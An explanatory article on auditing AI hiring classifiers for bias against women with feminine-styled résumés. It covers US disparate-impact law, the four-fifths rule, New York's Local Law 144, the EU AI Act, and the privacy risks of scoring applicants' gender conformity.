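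The same logic applies if software passes more masculine résumés but managers prefer feminine ones. Suppose 100 women have feminine résumés and 100 have masculine ones. Software passes 60 of the feminine résumés and 80 of the masculine ones, and managers then interview 40% and 30% of the women whose résumés they see. Each group gets 24 interviews, but 20 more women with feminine résumés never reached a manager.

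However, Teal doesn't make this example illegal. The test in that case had unequal pass rates for two racial groups, and race is a protected characteristic. If software passes women and men at equal rates, there is no such disparity by sex, even if it favours some women over others. A lawyer could argue that the model's response to feminine wording is a separate practice. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a court analyse a process as a whole if its elements can't be separated, and a single score from a language model may be hard to separate into elements.

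Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order didn't change the statute, so applicants can still sue.

### The ban on separate cut-offs

The 1991 Act also makes it unlawful to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of sex, which is a serious problem for setting separate thresholds for men and women. It isn't settled whether every occupation classifier counts as an employment-related test. The argument that one does is stronger for software that scores applicants than for a search engine that labels web pages.

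A US employer could therefore take a legal risk to equalise the rates and still not change how the women rank against each other. Decoupled classifiers, which score women and men with different models, may carry the same legal risk. Methods that use gender only during training avoid an explicit adjustment when someone applies, but they aren't guaranteed to be lawful or to treat women fairly.

### What auditors calculate

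US regulators use a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. It starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the employer selects:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes this as a comparison with the majority group, but the guidelines use whichever group has the highest rate. A ratio of 0.80 or higher can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

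New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before their use. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, they base the ratios on the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample (the scoring rate) instead of the selection rate. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

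The six women surgeons from the earlier example show what this misses. Suppose they apply along with six men. The median of the twelve scores is 0.65:

| | Above the median | Below the median | Scoring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | A (0.95), C (0.80), B (0.70) | E (0.60), D (0.55), F (0.30) | 50% |
| Men | 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.58, 0.50, 0.35 | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.00, the best possible result. If the employer interviews everyone above the median, the system also passes the four-fifths rule, again with a ratio of 1.00. Yet r_c is −0.886, and the three women below the median are the three with the most feminine biographies.

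Auditors could apply the same arithmetic within each gender. In the earlier invented audit by thirds of the femininity score, the women's lowest rate divided by their highest is 0.60/0.82, or 0.73, compared with 0.95 for the men. The 95% interval for the women's ratio is about 0.64 to 0.83, so the gap among women is clear, but the true ratio could be slightly above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. No law applies the four-fifths rule to thirds of a femininity score.

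The city's guidance limits Local Law 144 to candidates who have applied for a specific position and employees seeking promotion. The law therefore doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, the tasks for which an occupation classifier is most likely to be useful.

We can also learn little about non-binary applicants from the ratios by sex. *gender.neutral@work.de* reports an experiment in which participants were less likely to hire applicants who asked for gender-neutral forms of address than those who asked for masculine ones (odds ratio 0.61). Comparing women with men wouldn't reveal that penalty.

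### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, explicitly including software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It therefore covers more of the search for candidates than New York's law does. An occupation classifier built for recruiters would probably count as high-risk, but one that only labels people in a general search engine might not.

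Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must manage risks, document the systems, keep records and design them so that people can oversee them. They must also examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take steps to reduce those biases. Employers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell workers before using it in the workplace, and tell candidates when it helps make decisions about them.

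The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness measure. For hiring systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance, so no independent auditor is required. A provider could report r_c, but could also argue that comparing women with men is enough. EU equality law also compares groups, since it defines indirect sex discrimination as a neutral practice that puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other.

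The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on hiring systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A proposal alone doesn't change the binding date, which employers can find in the current consolidated text.

### Should audits include a within-group measure?

The best argument for adding one, which De-Arteaga makes in Blumberg's article, is that an employer may otherwise believe it has solved a problem that remains. Auditors already have the scores and, in many cases, people's gender. To calculate r_c, they need only one more number for each text, and an employer could use the result to choose a different model that finds suitable candidates just as well.

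A within-group measure would also suit a legal tradition that protects individuals. In Connecticut v. Teal, the Supreme Court held that good overall promotion numbers for Black candidates did not excuse a test that disproportionately excluded them. A within-group measure would give a woman some evidence about how a system treats people like her, even if current law gives her no clear claim.

The case against making this measure compulsory is currently stronger, because nobody has shown that the femininity score ranks whole biographies as readers would. Companies could also game the requirement by training several norm scorers and reporting the one with the weakest correlation. A negative r_c may reflect differences in people's specialties, so a pass mark could push companies to raise the scores of people with less relevant experience.

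Norm scorers don't transfer easily between kinds of text either. Parasurama told Emory Goizueta Business School that "married" and references to parenthood pointed to men in the résumés from technology firms, although people might expect them to point to women. An auditor would need a new scorer for each kind of text, and training it requires gender labels that an employer may not have.

Scoring how well applicants fit gender norms also raises a privacy objection, because telling an employer that a woman is unusually masculine discloses more than her gender. The employer could use the score to guess whether she is gay or transgender, and the guess could harm her whether or not it was right. Applicants didn't submit their résumés to be scored this way. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals sexual orientation counts as sensitive data, so a company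 that stored femininity scores could face strict limits on their use.

An independent auditor could reduce the risk by calculating the scores separately from the hiring system, reporting only totals for large groups and deleting the individual scores. It would be better to avoid scoring applicants at all and instead test the hiring software on résumés rewritten in different styles but with the same facts. This test requires no guesses about real people. It would show whether the software responds to those styles, but not how many real applicants it affects.
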